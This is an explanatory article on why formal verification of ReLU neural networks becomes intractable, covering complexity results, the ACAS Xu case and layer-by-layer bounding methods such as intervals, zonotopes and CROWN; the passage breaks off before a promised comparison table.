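# Why neural network verification stops scaling, and how sparsity, symmetry and algebraic structure help

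## What verifying a network means

Verifying a neural network means proving that the trained network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a given set. The set is usually infinite, for example all images that differ slightly from one photograph, or all positions and speeds that two aircraft might have. Such a proof matters most where one wrong output can do serious harm, as in avionics, driving or medical diagnosis. The time verification takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and faster methods often end without an answer.

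A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another by alternating two simple steps. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a fixed vector, and then an activation function bends the result. The most common activation in verification work is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU network with L hidden layers computes

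h₀ = x

hₖ = ReLU(Wₖ hₖ₋₁ + bₖ) for k = 1, …, L

f(x) = W₍L₊₁₎ h₍L₎ + b₍L₊₁₎

Training sets the weights W and the vectors b, which stay fixed during verification. Each entry of hₖ is a neuron. The depth of the network is L, the number of hidden layers, and its width is the largest number of neurons in any hidden layer.

### Specifications and certificates

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual definition of a specification, which is a pair of conditions, one on the network's input and one on its output. The verification problem is to decide whether every input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second. Most tools search for a counterexample, which is an allowed input with a forbidden output. The result "unsat" (unsatisfiable) can therefore confuse newcomers, because it means that no counterexample exists and the network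 meets the specification.

The most studied specification is local robustness, which requires a classifier to give the same answer for every input within a distance ε of a given input x₀. Distance is usually measured so that every pixel or sensor reading may change by up to ε at the same time. A classifier computes one score per class and picks the highest, so robustness means that the original class's score minus each rival's score stays above zero for every allowed input. These differences are linear in the scores, so a verifier can compute them by adding one more layer to the network. It then has to check whether the minimum of each difference over the allowed inputs is above zero.

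Local robustness does not imply accuracy, since a classifier that gives every image the same label is locally robust everywhere. A proof of local robustness for one photograph also covers only images close to that photograph.

A verifier can return three answers, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes as 1 for proved, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for inconclusive. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness is essential but not enough, since a program that always answered "inconclusive" would be sound but useless. A certificate is a sound proof that the specification holds, and an incomplete method can still produce one. Completeness doesn't limit running time, so a complete verifier can still reach its time limit without an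 answer.

### Why testing falls short

Testing a network on one input proves nothing about nearby inputs. The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype networks take five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and score five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report that earlier certification methods included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which they consider insufficient to show that a continuous network never behaves incorrectly.

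The encounters would cover the input space sparsely even if their inputs were evenly spaced. The prototype consists of 45 networks. If each encounter supplied one input, each network would receive about 33,000, enough for a grid with eight values for each of the five readings (8⁵ = 32,768). The distance reading runs from 0 to 60,760 feet, so neighbouring grid values would be more than 7,500 feet apart. One property that Katz and colleagues later proved concerns an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet ahead, and that whole range can fall between two grid values. A real encounter supplies many inputs, because the aircraft move, but even a thousand times as many inputs would allow only about 32 values per reading.

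A network can also have a fault that lies entirely between test points, however close together they are. The expression ReLU(x − a + δ) − 2·ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − δ), which uses three neurons, is zero except within δ of the point a, where it rises to a spike. A large output weight can make the spike arbitrarily tall, but no test outside that interval will reveal it.

Clever sampling reduces the risk but does not remove it. SobolBox, a tool in the field's annual competition, samples the input set, improves the most extreme samples by optimisation, and reports that a property holds if the extremes it found stay within the limits. Its description in the competition report (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*) calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox gave 115 such answers on the ACAS Xu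 problems without a penalty, but two of its results on a set of image-generating networks were penalised as wrong.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and one hidden layer with two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), f = h₁ + h₂

The specification is that f ≤ 2.5 on the whole square. Each of the two neurons is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, outputting zero, so there are four combinations. For each combination, the network is a linear function, and the inputs that produce that combination form a linear region. Here the linear regions are the four triangles formed by the square's diagonals.

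| h₁ | h₂ | Region | f on the region | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ ≥ −x₂ | 2x₁ | 2, along the edge x₁ = 1 |
| active | inactive | x₂ ≥ x₁ and x₂ ≥ −x₁ | x₁ + x₂ | 2, at (1, 1) |
| inactive | active | x₂ ≤ x₁ and x₂ ≤ −x₁ | x₁ − x₂ | 2, at (1, −1) |
| inactive | inactive | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ ≤ −x₂ | 0 | 0 |

A linear function on a triangle takes its maximum at a corner, so twelve corner checks are enough to decide whether the specification holds. It does, because the true maximum is 2. If the limit were 1.5, the input (1, 0) in the same table would be a counterexample, since its output is 2.

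Interval arithmetic gives a bound with less computation. Since x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2. Each hidden neuron therefore lies between 0 and 2, and f between 0 and 4. This calculation is sound and needs no cases, but its upper limit is twice the true maximum. It proves f ≤ 5 but cannot prove f ≤ 2.5, which is also true, so a failed certificate is not evidence that the network is faulty. The bound is loose because h₁ reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h₂ only at (1, −1), and the interval calculation does not account for both neurons having the same inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, use the same weights without the ReLUs and find the same factor of two.

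Both neurons in the example are unstable, meaning that the computed bounds allow their inputs to be either positive or negative within the input set. Instability depends on the input set as well as the network. If we shrink the square to the points within 0.25 of (0.75, 0) in each coordinate, both neurons receive inputs between 0.25 and 1.25. They are then always active, so f equals 2x₁ and the verifier has one case to check instead of four. Instability also depends on the bounds. A loose bound can make a neuron count as unstable even though its input never changes sign, and the verifier then has to consider a case that never occurs.

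A network's Lipschitz constant and its output at a single point can also prove a bound. The constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. If we measure input change by the largest change in any one coordinate, the expressions 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ in the table each change by at most 2 per unit, so the constant is 2. The output at the centre of the square is 0, and every other point lies within distance 1 of the centre, so f ≤ 2 everywhere on the square.

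Finding the exact constant required the full list of regions. A simpler estimate goes layer by layer. Each hidden neuron can change by up to 2 per unit, and the output adds two of them, so the estimate is 4. With this constant, the single test proves only that f ≤ 4, but more tests can make up for the looser constant. If we divide the square into sixteen cells and evaluate f at each centre, the largest output is 1.5. No point is further than 0.25 from the centre of its cell, so f ≤ 1.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 2.5, which is just enough. With five inputs, the same grid would need 1,024 evaluations. With the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image, it would need 4³⁰⁷², a number with 1,850 digits.

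### Where the cost comes from

Three separate costs are visible in this small example.

A network with n unstable neurons can require examining up to 2ⁿ combinations. Two neurons gave four, and 300 could give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete for ReLU networks, which in practice means that no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

The interval calculation gave a bound of 4 instead of 2 after one hidden layer. In a deeper network, the next layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and usually widens them further.

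Every bound takes time and memory to compute, and better bounds need more memory because they keep track of how neurons depend on shared inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons with 4,096 inputs. Its weights alone occupy about 4 gigabytes, and one run of a linear bounding method on a batch of 2,048 inputs used nearly 27 gigabytes of graphics-card memory at its peak.

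Reducing one of these requirements can increase another. A verifier that spends longer on each bound gets a tighter one and may need to check fewer cases, but whether this reduces the total time depends on the network. Reducing one requirement can also leave the others unchanged. For example, halving the memory does not reduce the number of cases.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

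Before 2017, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, typically with 10 to 20 neurons in one hidden layer. Katz and colleagues applied their verifier, Reluplex, to ACAS Xu, whose designers wanted to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 networks that fit in 3 megabytes. Each network has six hidden layers and 300 ReLU neurons in total. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as two variables, lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function, and corrects the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive, only after the same neuron has needed five corrections.

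This avoided most of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often tightened the bounds enough to fix all the others. Run times still varied enormously. For one input point, proving local robustness took 6 seconds at a distance of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 at 0.05 and 14,560 at 0.1. The last proof took about 2,400 times as long as the first, for a distance ten times larger. This would be expected if more neurons become unstable as the input set grows, but the paper gives no counts of unstable neurons for these runs. The slowest proof to finish showed that one network outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is sufficiently distant. It took 180,288 seconds, or about 50 hours, and 548,496 splits. An attempt to verify another property, on a larger input set, timed out. For a third property, Reluplex found a counterexample, which confirmed a discrepancy with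 the lookup table that simulations had already shown.

Verifying the same networks is now routine. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools solved all 186 standard ACAS Xu problems in 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

A verification procedure that is sound in theory may not be sound when implemented. Reluplex is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but its implementation used floating-point numbers for speed, and Katz and colleagues state that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness. The network's own computations are also rounded, so *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes the theoretical network, a function on real numbers, from the deployed network.

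Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that exceeded the specification's limits by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules check each counterexample against the original limits, in one fixed software environment. The tools still have ordinary bugs. In the 2026 main track, eight of the thirteen tools had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or as missing its counterexample. The overall winner had one such result, and a new tool with a late bug had 955. The reliability of a verification claim therefore depends on which program produced it and on whether the proof covers real-number arithmetic or the rounded arithmetic of the deployed network.

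### Three kinds of structure

All the costs above assume a network with no helpful pattern in it. Many networks have one.

Sparsity means that most possible connections are absent. Suppose twenty hidden neurons each have a different input and the output is their sum. Because the neurons share no inputs, a verifier can maximise each one separately, which takes 40 cases instead of 2²⁰ (about a million).

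The hand-checked network has a symmetry. Replacing x₂ by −x₂ swaps h₁ and h₂ and leaves their sum unchanged, so f is invariant under this reflection, meaning that its output stays the same. The third row of the table is the mirror image of the second, and a proof for the upper half of the square also covers the lower half.

Algebraic constraints appear when polynomials describe the network exactly. If squaring replaces the ReLU in the example, the output becomes (x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)² = 2x₁² + 2x₂². The inputs whose output is 2.5 form a circle around the origin with radius √1.25, about 1.118. From the input (0.5, 0), the shortest straight-line change that reaches the limit is √1.25 − 0.5, or about 0.618. This calculation gives the exact distance without case splits or loose bounds, but only for the squared network, not the original ReLU network.

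## Estimating the worst case from depth, width and input dimension

The count of up to 2ⁿ cases for n unstable neurons applies to only one method, and a better one might need far fewer. Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no method is fast on every network. It also shows how the worst case depends on depth, width and the number of inputs.

### Turning a logic problem into a network

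A yes/no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Deciding whether a network has a counterexample is in NP because a list of the neurons active at the counterexample serves as the proof. Once the list is fixed, the network is a linear function on a region defined by linear inequalities. Linear programming, the standard way to optimise a linear function under such inequalities, then finds the largest output in that region in polynomial time.

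A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. Katz and colleagues proved that ReLU verification is NP-complete, and four years later Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange published a proof that it remains NP-complete "even for the simplest neural networks", in the words of their title.

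Deciding whether a specification holds is coNP-complete. One input that violates a specification proves that it fails, but nobody knows of a kind of short proof that works for every specification that holds. If none exists, as most complexity theorists expect, then some specifications that hold have only very long proofs.

A proof of NP-hardness translates a problem already known to be hard, usually 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", each with three literals. A literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. An assignment satisfies a clause if it makes at least one of the clause's literals true. The problem is to decide whether some assignment satisfies every clause.

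Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, builds a network with one hidden layer from any such formula. Each variable becomes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A literal has the value ℓ = xᵢ, or ℓ = 1 − xᵢ if it is negated. Each clause gets four neurons:

- three literal neurons, ReLU(ℓ − 1/2), each with output weight 2/3
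- one correction neuron, ReLU((ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃)/3 − 1/3), with output weight −1

The contribution of one clause to the output depends on how many of its literals are true:

| True literals | Literal neurons, weighted | Correction neuron, weighted | Clause total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

A satisfied clause adds 1/3 however many of its literals are true, and an unsatisfied clause adds nothing. Without the correction neuron, extra true literals in one clause could make up for an unsatisfied clause elsewhere.

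The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so we have to check that no intermediate point gives a higher output. Let δ be the distance from an input to the nearer of 0 and 1. A literal neuron, with its output weight, contributes (ℓ − δ)/3. (If ℓ is at least 1/2, then δ = 1 − ℓ and both expressions equal (2ℓ − 1)/3. If ℓ is smaller, then δ = ℓ and both are zero.) Write L for the average of the three literal values and D for the sum of their three distances. The clause then contributes

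L − D/3 − ReLU(L − 1/3) = min(L, 1/3) − D/3.

Now round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1. If the rounded assignment satisfies the clause, the clause contributes 1/3 after rounding, and the formula shows that it could not have contributed more before. If the rounded assignment does not satisfy the clause, all three literals were nearer to 0 than to 1 (or exactly halfway), so L = D/3. The clause then contributed at most 0 before rounding and contributes exactly 0 afterwards. Rounding therefore never lowers the output, and for a formula with m clauses

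maximum output = (m − u)/3,

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied.

The specification "the output is at most m/3 − 1/6" completes the reduction. If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, the output reaches m/3 and the specification fails. Otherwise the output is at most (m − 1)/3 and the specification holds. A fast complete verifier for these networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. For example, a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network with 100 inputs and 1,600 hidden neurons.

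For example, three variables allow eight clauses, one for each pattern of negations, and every assignment leaves exactly one clause unsatisfied. The network built from these clauses has 32 neurons and a maximum output of 7/3. At the centre of the cube, where every input is 1/2, its output is −4/3. Soltanalian also built networks from 18 random formulas, with 72 to 188 neurons each, and used an exact solver to find their maxima, which matched the formula for the maximum up to rounding error.

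Every hidden neuron in this construction has at most three inputs. Sparse connections and a single hidden layer are therefore not enough to make verification tractable.

### Approximate answers are hard too

A verifier doesn't need the exact maximum if it can get a good upper bound, but finding one is also hard in the worst case. A 2001 theorem by Johan Håstad implies that it is NP-hard to tell formulas in which some assignment satisfies every clause from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than nine tenths of them. In the network above, the maximum is m/3 for the first type and at most 0.3m for the second. A polynomial-time method that always gave an upper bound less than 11 percent above the true maximum could therefore tell the two types apart.

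*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that approximating the maximum within any constant factor is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. The proof uses networks whose maximum is positive if a certain combinatorial problem has a solution and at most zero otherwise. An estimate within any constant factor has the right sign, so it would solve the problem. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time bounding method, including interval arithmetic, is therefore loose on some networks.

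Froese and colleagues prove that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard with one hidden layer, and that approximating it within any factor is NP-hard with two. A specification can still be easy to verify if the true maximum is far below the limit, because a loose upper bound may be enough.

### Counting linear regions

The number of linear regions often gives a better estimate of the worst case than 2ⁿ. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, each neuron switches between active and inactive along a straight line, and these n lines divide the plane into the linear regions. The k-th line crosses at most k − 1 earlier lines and adds at most k regions, so there are at most 1 + n(n + 1)/2 regions. For n = 100 this is 5,051, so almost all of the about 10³⁰ combinations of neuron states never occur.

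With d inputs the lines become hyperplanes, and the number of pieces grows in proportion to nᵈ. Inside one piece the first layer is linear, so each neuron in the second layer again switches along a hyperplane and can cut that piece further, into as many as about nᵈ smaller ones. After h hidden layers the number of regions is at most of the order of

(nᵈ)ʰ = nʰᵈ.

Froese and colleagues describe an exact verifier that follows this argument. It stores each region as a list of linear inequalities and the linear function the network computes there. At each layer, it divides each region along the new hyperplanes and uses linear programming to discard pieces with no interior. Finally, it solves one linear program for each combination of region and output condition. The total running time is nʰᵈ times a polynomial in the size of the problem.

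For layers of 100 neurons, the two ways of counting give:

| Hidden layers (h) | Inputs (d) | Regions, nʰᵈ | Combinations of states, 2ʰⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10⁴ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1 | 5 | 10¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 2 | 5 | 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |
| 5 | 5 | 10⁵⁰ | 3.3 × 10¹⁵⁰ |
| 1 | 3,072 | 10⁶¹⁴⁴ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

A verifier that checks a million regions per second would need about three hours for 10¹⁰ regions and about three million years for 10²⁰. A network cannot have more regions than it has combinations of neuron states. In the last row, which has as many inputs as a small colour image, the region formula nʰᵈ exceeds that limit and is useless. The sensible estimate is therefore the smaller of nʰᵈ and the number of combinations. With 100 neurons per layer, nʰᵈ is smaller for networks with up to 15 inputs.

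Only unstable neurons can cut the input set, so n can stand for the largest number of them in any layer.

For an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, the region formula gives 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. This is far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of neuron states, and far more than the 548,496 splits in the slowest proof that Reluplex completed. The formula gives an upper bound for every network of a given shape, but it does not predict the running time for a particular one.

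### Does it help to have few inputs?

The running time nʰᵈ is polynomial in n once h and d are fixed, but the power of n grows with both. A running time like 2ᵈ · n² would be far better. For n = 1,000 and d = 10, it is about 10⁹, whereas nʰᵈ is 10³⁰ even when h = 1. Computer scientists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable with respect to d if some method solves it in time f(d) · Nᶜ, where N is the size of the problem, f can be any function, and the power c does not depend on d. Any exponential growth is then limited to f(d), so large problems stay manageable as long as d is small.

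Some questions about networks are fixed-parameter tractable, such as whether a network with a single hidden layer ever gives the same output for two different inputs, which takes time (d + 1)ᵈ multiplied by a polynomial. Whether verification is also in this class was an open question until Froese and colleagues answered it. To state their answer, we need a way to rank problems that seem to lie outside the class.

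The standard example of such a problem is clique, which is to decide whether a graph with N nodes contains k nodes that are all connected to each other. Trying every group of k nodes takes about Nᵏ steps, and nobody has found a method that takes f(k) · Nᶜ steps. A similar problem is to decide whether a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can output "true" when exactly k of its inputs are true. This problem seems to get harder when paths through the circuit can pass through more large gates, meaning gates with at least three inputs.

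The W-hierarchy turns this into a scale. The class W[t] contains every problem that translates into circuits of some fixed depth with at most t large gates on any path. The translation may change k, but the new value may depend only on the old one. Clique is one of the hardest problems in W[1]. A problem is W[t]-hard if every problem in W[t] translates into it. Most researchers believe that no W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable and that each level of the hierarchy is strictly larger than the one before.

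Froese and colleagues prove that verifying networks with h hidden layers is W[h]-hard with respect to the number of inputs, so each extra hidden layer raises the hardness by one level of the W hierarchy.

For one hidden layer, the reduction starts from a version of clique in which every node has one of k colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour. The network has one input per colour, and each node has its own number, such as 1 for a red node, 4 for a green node and 13 for a blue node. Each node uses three neurons to add a narrow spike of height 1 to the output where its colour's input equals its number. Each edge adds a spike where the inputs for its two colours add up to the sum of its nodes' numbers, so an edge between the red and green nodes adds one where x₁ + x₂ = 5. The numbers are chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. With three colours, the output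 can gain at most 1 from each of three node spikes and three edge spikes. It reaches 6 if the graph contains the required triangle and stays at 5 or below if it does not. Since the network has only k inputs, a fixed-parameter method for verification would give one for clique.

Deeper networks can simulate circuits more directly. The inputs encode which variables are true, the first hidden layer decodes them, each further hidden layer computes one layer of large AND or OR gates, and the output combines the results.

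A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, gives a sharper bound. It is the conjecture that no method solves 3-SAT with v variables in time 2 to a power that grows more slowly than v. If it is true, the exponent of N in the running time of verification must grow at least in proportion to d for any fixed number of hidden layers, and at least in proportion to the number of layers for a fixed number of inputs. Region enumeration is then essentially the best possible method in the worst case. A constant factor in the exponent could still matter, since a method with running time n to the power hd/2 would reduce 10⁵⁰ to 10²⁵ without contradicting the hypothesis.

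Froese and colleagues show that if depth is unlimited, verification is NP-hard even with a single input. The digits of one number can list all k true variables, and the network reads them with one hidden layer per digit.

### How narrow can a hard network be?

Those single-input networks have wide layers, and the classical reductions from SAT use one neuron per Boolean variable, so neither shows whether verification becomes easy when every layer has only a few neurons. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for networks with one input between 0 and 1.

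Networks of width 1 are easy to verify. Each layer maps one number to another monotonically, so the whole network is monotonic too. Each ReLU adds at most two bends, and a network with L hidden layers has at most 2L + 2 linear pieces. With 100 hidden layers, a verifier has at most 202 pieces to check and can list them directly. At width 4 and the same depth, the region formula allows about 4¹⁰⁰, or 10⁶⁰, pieces.

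Bournez and colleagues prove that verification on the interval from 0 to 1 is NP-complete for networks of width 4. The complexity for widths 2 and 3 on this interval remains open, but they conjecture that width 2 is already NP-hard.

Their proof stores a whole assignment in one number, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Numbers that start with the digit 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. A ReLU network is continuous, so it needs the gap between these ranges to change its output from one value to the other. Ordinary binary would not work because its first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, which leaves no gap.

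The network reads the digits one at a time and tracks the clauses with a second stored number. At the start of each clause, it divides that number by four and adds 3/4. When it finds the first true literal in the clause, it subtracts the 3/4. After the last clause, the number is zero only if the assignment satisfies the formula. The layers stay narrow because the network reuses the same few neurons' worth of storage, and the depth grows with the number of variables times the number of clauses.

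A difficulty remains, because most numbers between 0 and 1 do not encode any assignment, and the network might output zero at one of them. The fractal gadget filters these numbers out. In its ideal form it is the function

F(x) = 4x − 1 if x is at least 1/4 and below 1/2,

F(x) = 4x − 3 if x is at least 3/4,

F(x) = 1 otherwise.

F removes a leading base-4 digit of 1 or 3 and sends every other number to 1, where it stays. Applying F repeatedly to 7/16 gives 3/4 and then 0, while applying it to 0.3 gives 0.2 and then 1. For v variables, applying this small function v times gives zero at exactly the 2ᵛ valid encodings, which form one stage of a fractal.

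F has jumps at 1/4 and 3/4, so the actual gadget replaces each jump with a steep ramp of width ε. The ramps create some false zeros, all very close to shorter valid encodings, and a further filter maps these zeros close to complete encodings. The final output is the number of unsatisfied clauses plus the gadget's error. It reaches zero if the formula is satisfiable and is at least 1/2 everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable.

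The construction needs far more precision than standard double-precision arithmetic provides. For 10 variables and 40 clauses, the value of ε in the proof is about 10⁻¹⁴⁸², while the smallest positive double-precision number is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. The theorem concerns exact arithmetic on fractions with very many digits. A deployed network with one single-precision input can receive only about 1.07 billion values between 0 and 1, so a computer can run it on every one. The theorem still shows that no general method can rely on narrow layers alone to guarantee fast verification in exact arithmetic.

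In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) reach the same conclusion for width-4 networks with four inputs, using a different construction that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. They also study systems that repeatedly apply the same network to its own output, as in a control loop, and ask whether any allowed starting point ever leads to a forbidden state.

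The complexity depends on how the time limit is written. If the problem's size grows in proportion to the number of steps, the question is NP-complete. If the limit is written in binary, where a million steps take only 20 digits, the question is NEXP-complete, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. With no time limit, the question is undecidable, so no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. For smooth activations such as tanh and the sigmoid, Bournez and colleagues prove that a version of a single verification query with a small tolerance is NP-complete at width 6.

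### Are only contrived networks hard?

All of these networks have carefully chosen weights, so the hardness might depend on exact coincidences among the weights that training would never produce and a little noise would destroy. The simplex method for linear programming is a precedent, since it takes exponential time on specially designed problems but is fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the difference with smoothed analysis, in which an opponent chooses the worst possible problem, random noise then changes its numbers slightly, and the running time is averaged over the noise.

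Soltanalian applies this test to verification. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, changes every weight and bias independently, and the results are rounded and kept between −2 and 2. If a sound and complete verifier had polynomial average running time on these noisy networks, whatever the original network was, randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most researchers consider this almost as unlikely as P = NP.

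The proof uses the four-neuron clauses and Håstad's gap. For a formula with m clauses, the maximum output is either m/3 or at most 0.3m, so a limit halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60, about 0.017m, on each side. The noise changes about 14 numbers per clause. The largest effects these changes could have add up to at most about 0.009m on average, which is smaller than the margin for any m. The chance that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), or about 1 in 3,000 for 64 clauses. Anyone with a fast verifier for noisy networks could therefore determine whether a formula is satisfiable by building its network, adding the noise and running the verifier.

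This argument depends on the gap. Without it, the two cases could differ by a single clause, leaving a margin of only 1/6, and the bound on the effect of the noise would exceed that margin at about 20 clauses.

The theorem answers the objection about exact coincidences, but its scope is narrow. An opponent still designs the original network, and the noise is small next to the gadget's main weights, most of which are between 1/3 and 1. Doubling the noise would push its average bound, about 0.018m, past the margin. The noise also adds no connections, so the network keeps its design. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard, or that noise cannot help a particular verifier. The result comes from a single-author technical report from July 2026, so it deserves more caution than the NP-completeness theorem, which several groups have proved in different ways.

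The table shows which restrictions make exact verification tractable in the worst case, under the usual complexity assumptions. Other restrictions can also help. For example, some questions about input-convex networks can be answered in polynomial time.

| Restriction | Tractable? | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Few inputs, any depth | No | NP-hard with one input |
| Few hidden layers, many inputs | No | NP-hard with one hidden layer, even if each neuron reads at most three inputs |
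| Few inputs and few hidden layers | Only for very small values | Cost of about nʰᵈ, and the exponent must grow with h and d |
| Width 1 | Yes | At most 2L + 2 linear pieces for L hidden layers |
| Width 2 or 3, one input between 0 and 1 | Unknown | Width 2 conjectured to be NP-hard |
| Width 4 | No | NP-complete in exact arithmetic |
| Small random noise on every weight | No | No polynomial average time for every original network; typical trained networks not covered |

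## Bounding a network layer by layer

Every polynomial-time bounding method is loose on some networks, but the methods differ greatly in how loose they are and how much computation they need. They all compute a range for each neuron, starting at the input and using the ranges of earlier layers to bound later ones. Interval arithmetic records only the ranges, while tighter methods also record how neurons depend on the input or on each other.

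### The triangle relaxation

Let z be the input of a ReLU neuron and y = ReLU(z) its output, and suppose that z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, then y = z, and if u ≤ 0, then y = 0, so a stable neuron causes no error. If the neuron is unstable, with l < 0 < u, the possible pairs (z, y) form a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). A relaxation replaces this line with a convex set, meaning a set that contains the straight segment between any two of its points. The smallest such set is the triangle with those three corners, which three inequalities describe:

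y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Rüdiger Ehlers proposed this relaxation for verification in 2017. No convex relaxation that considers only one neuron's z and y can be tighter.

The error is the height of the upper edge above the ReLU. To the left of zero the ReLU is flat and the edge rises, so the error grows. To the right of zero the error is −l(u − z)/(u − l), which shrinks as z increases. The largest gap is therefore at z = 0, where it equals

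g = −ul/(u − l).

For l = −1 and u = 3, the gap is 3/4. For l = −0.1 and u = 3, it is only about 0.1, so a neuron whose range barely crosses zero adds little error. A symmetric range from −r to r gives a gap of r/2, so wider ranges produce larger gaps, which in turn widen the ranges in the next layer.

### From intervals to linear programs

**Intervals.** Interval arithmetic stores a centre c and a radius r for each neuron. A layer with weights W and biases b turns them into Wc + b and |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU is then applied to both ends of each range. This takes two matrix-vector products per layer, or about 2Ln² multiplications for L layers of n neurons.

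**Zonotopes.** A zonotope writes every neuron in a layer as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared variables e₁, e₂, …, each between −1 and 1. Two neurons that depend on the same input share a variable, so their errors can cancel. Weights and biases act on this form exactly. For an unstable neuron, the method sets

y = λz + g/2 + (g/2)e₍new₎, with λ = u/(u − l),

which replaces the triangle with a parallelogram of height g. Each unstable neuron adds one variable, so the k-th layer can have about kn of them. The total cost is about L²n³/2 multiplications, if the network has at most n inputs.

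**Linear bounds.** The closely related methods CROWN and DeepPoly bound each unstable neuron with one upper and one lower line. The upper line is the upper edge of the triangle, and the lower line is y ≥ αz, which is sound for any slope α from 0 to 1. Both methods set α to minimize the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which gives α = 1 if u > −l and α = 0 if u < −l.

To find an upper bound on the output, the method replaces each neuron with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and its lower line if its coefficient is negative. It then multiplies by the previous layer's weights and repeats the substitution until only the inputs remain. The result has the form Ax + c. If each input can differ from its value in x₀ by up to ε, the maximum of Ax + c is Ax₀ + c + ε(|A₁| + |A₂| + …). Lower bounds work the same way with the lines swapped.

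Bounding a neuron in the k-th layer takes k steps back, and the method has to bound every earlier layer first. The amount of computation therefore grows with the square of the depth, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. For a whole layer, each step back multiplies two n × n matrices, so the total is again about L²n³/2 multiplications for each direction.

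**Optimised linear bounds.** Since every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, a program can search for better slopes and stop at any time with a valid bound. α-CROWN does this by gradient ascent, optimising the bounds on intermediate layers and on the output together. Each gradient step takes about as much computation as a full run of CROWN. α-CROWN is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

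**The triangle linear program** takes the most computation of these methods. It keeps all three inequalities for every unstable neuron and uses linear programming to find the largest output they allow. To get the tightest ranges for the hidden neurons as well, it must solve two linear programs per neuron.

The table compares the computing resources each method needs for ten layers of 1,000 neurons. It also gives the area each method allows for one neuron with l = −1 and u = 3.

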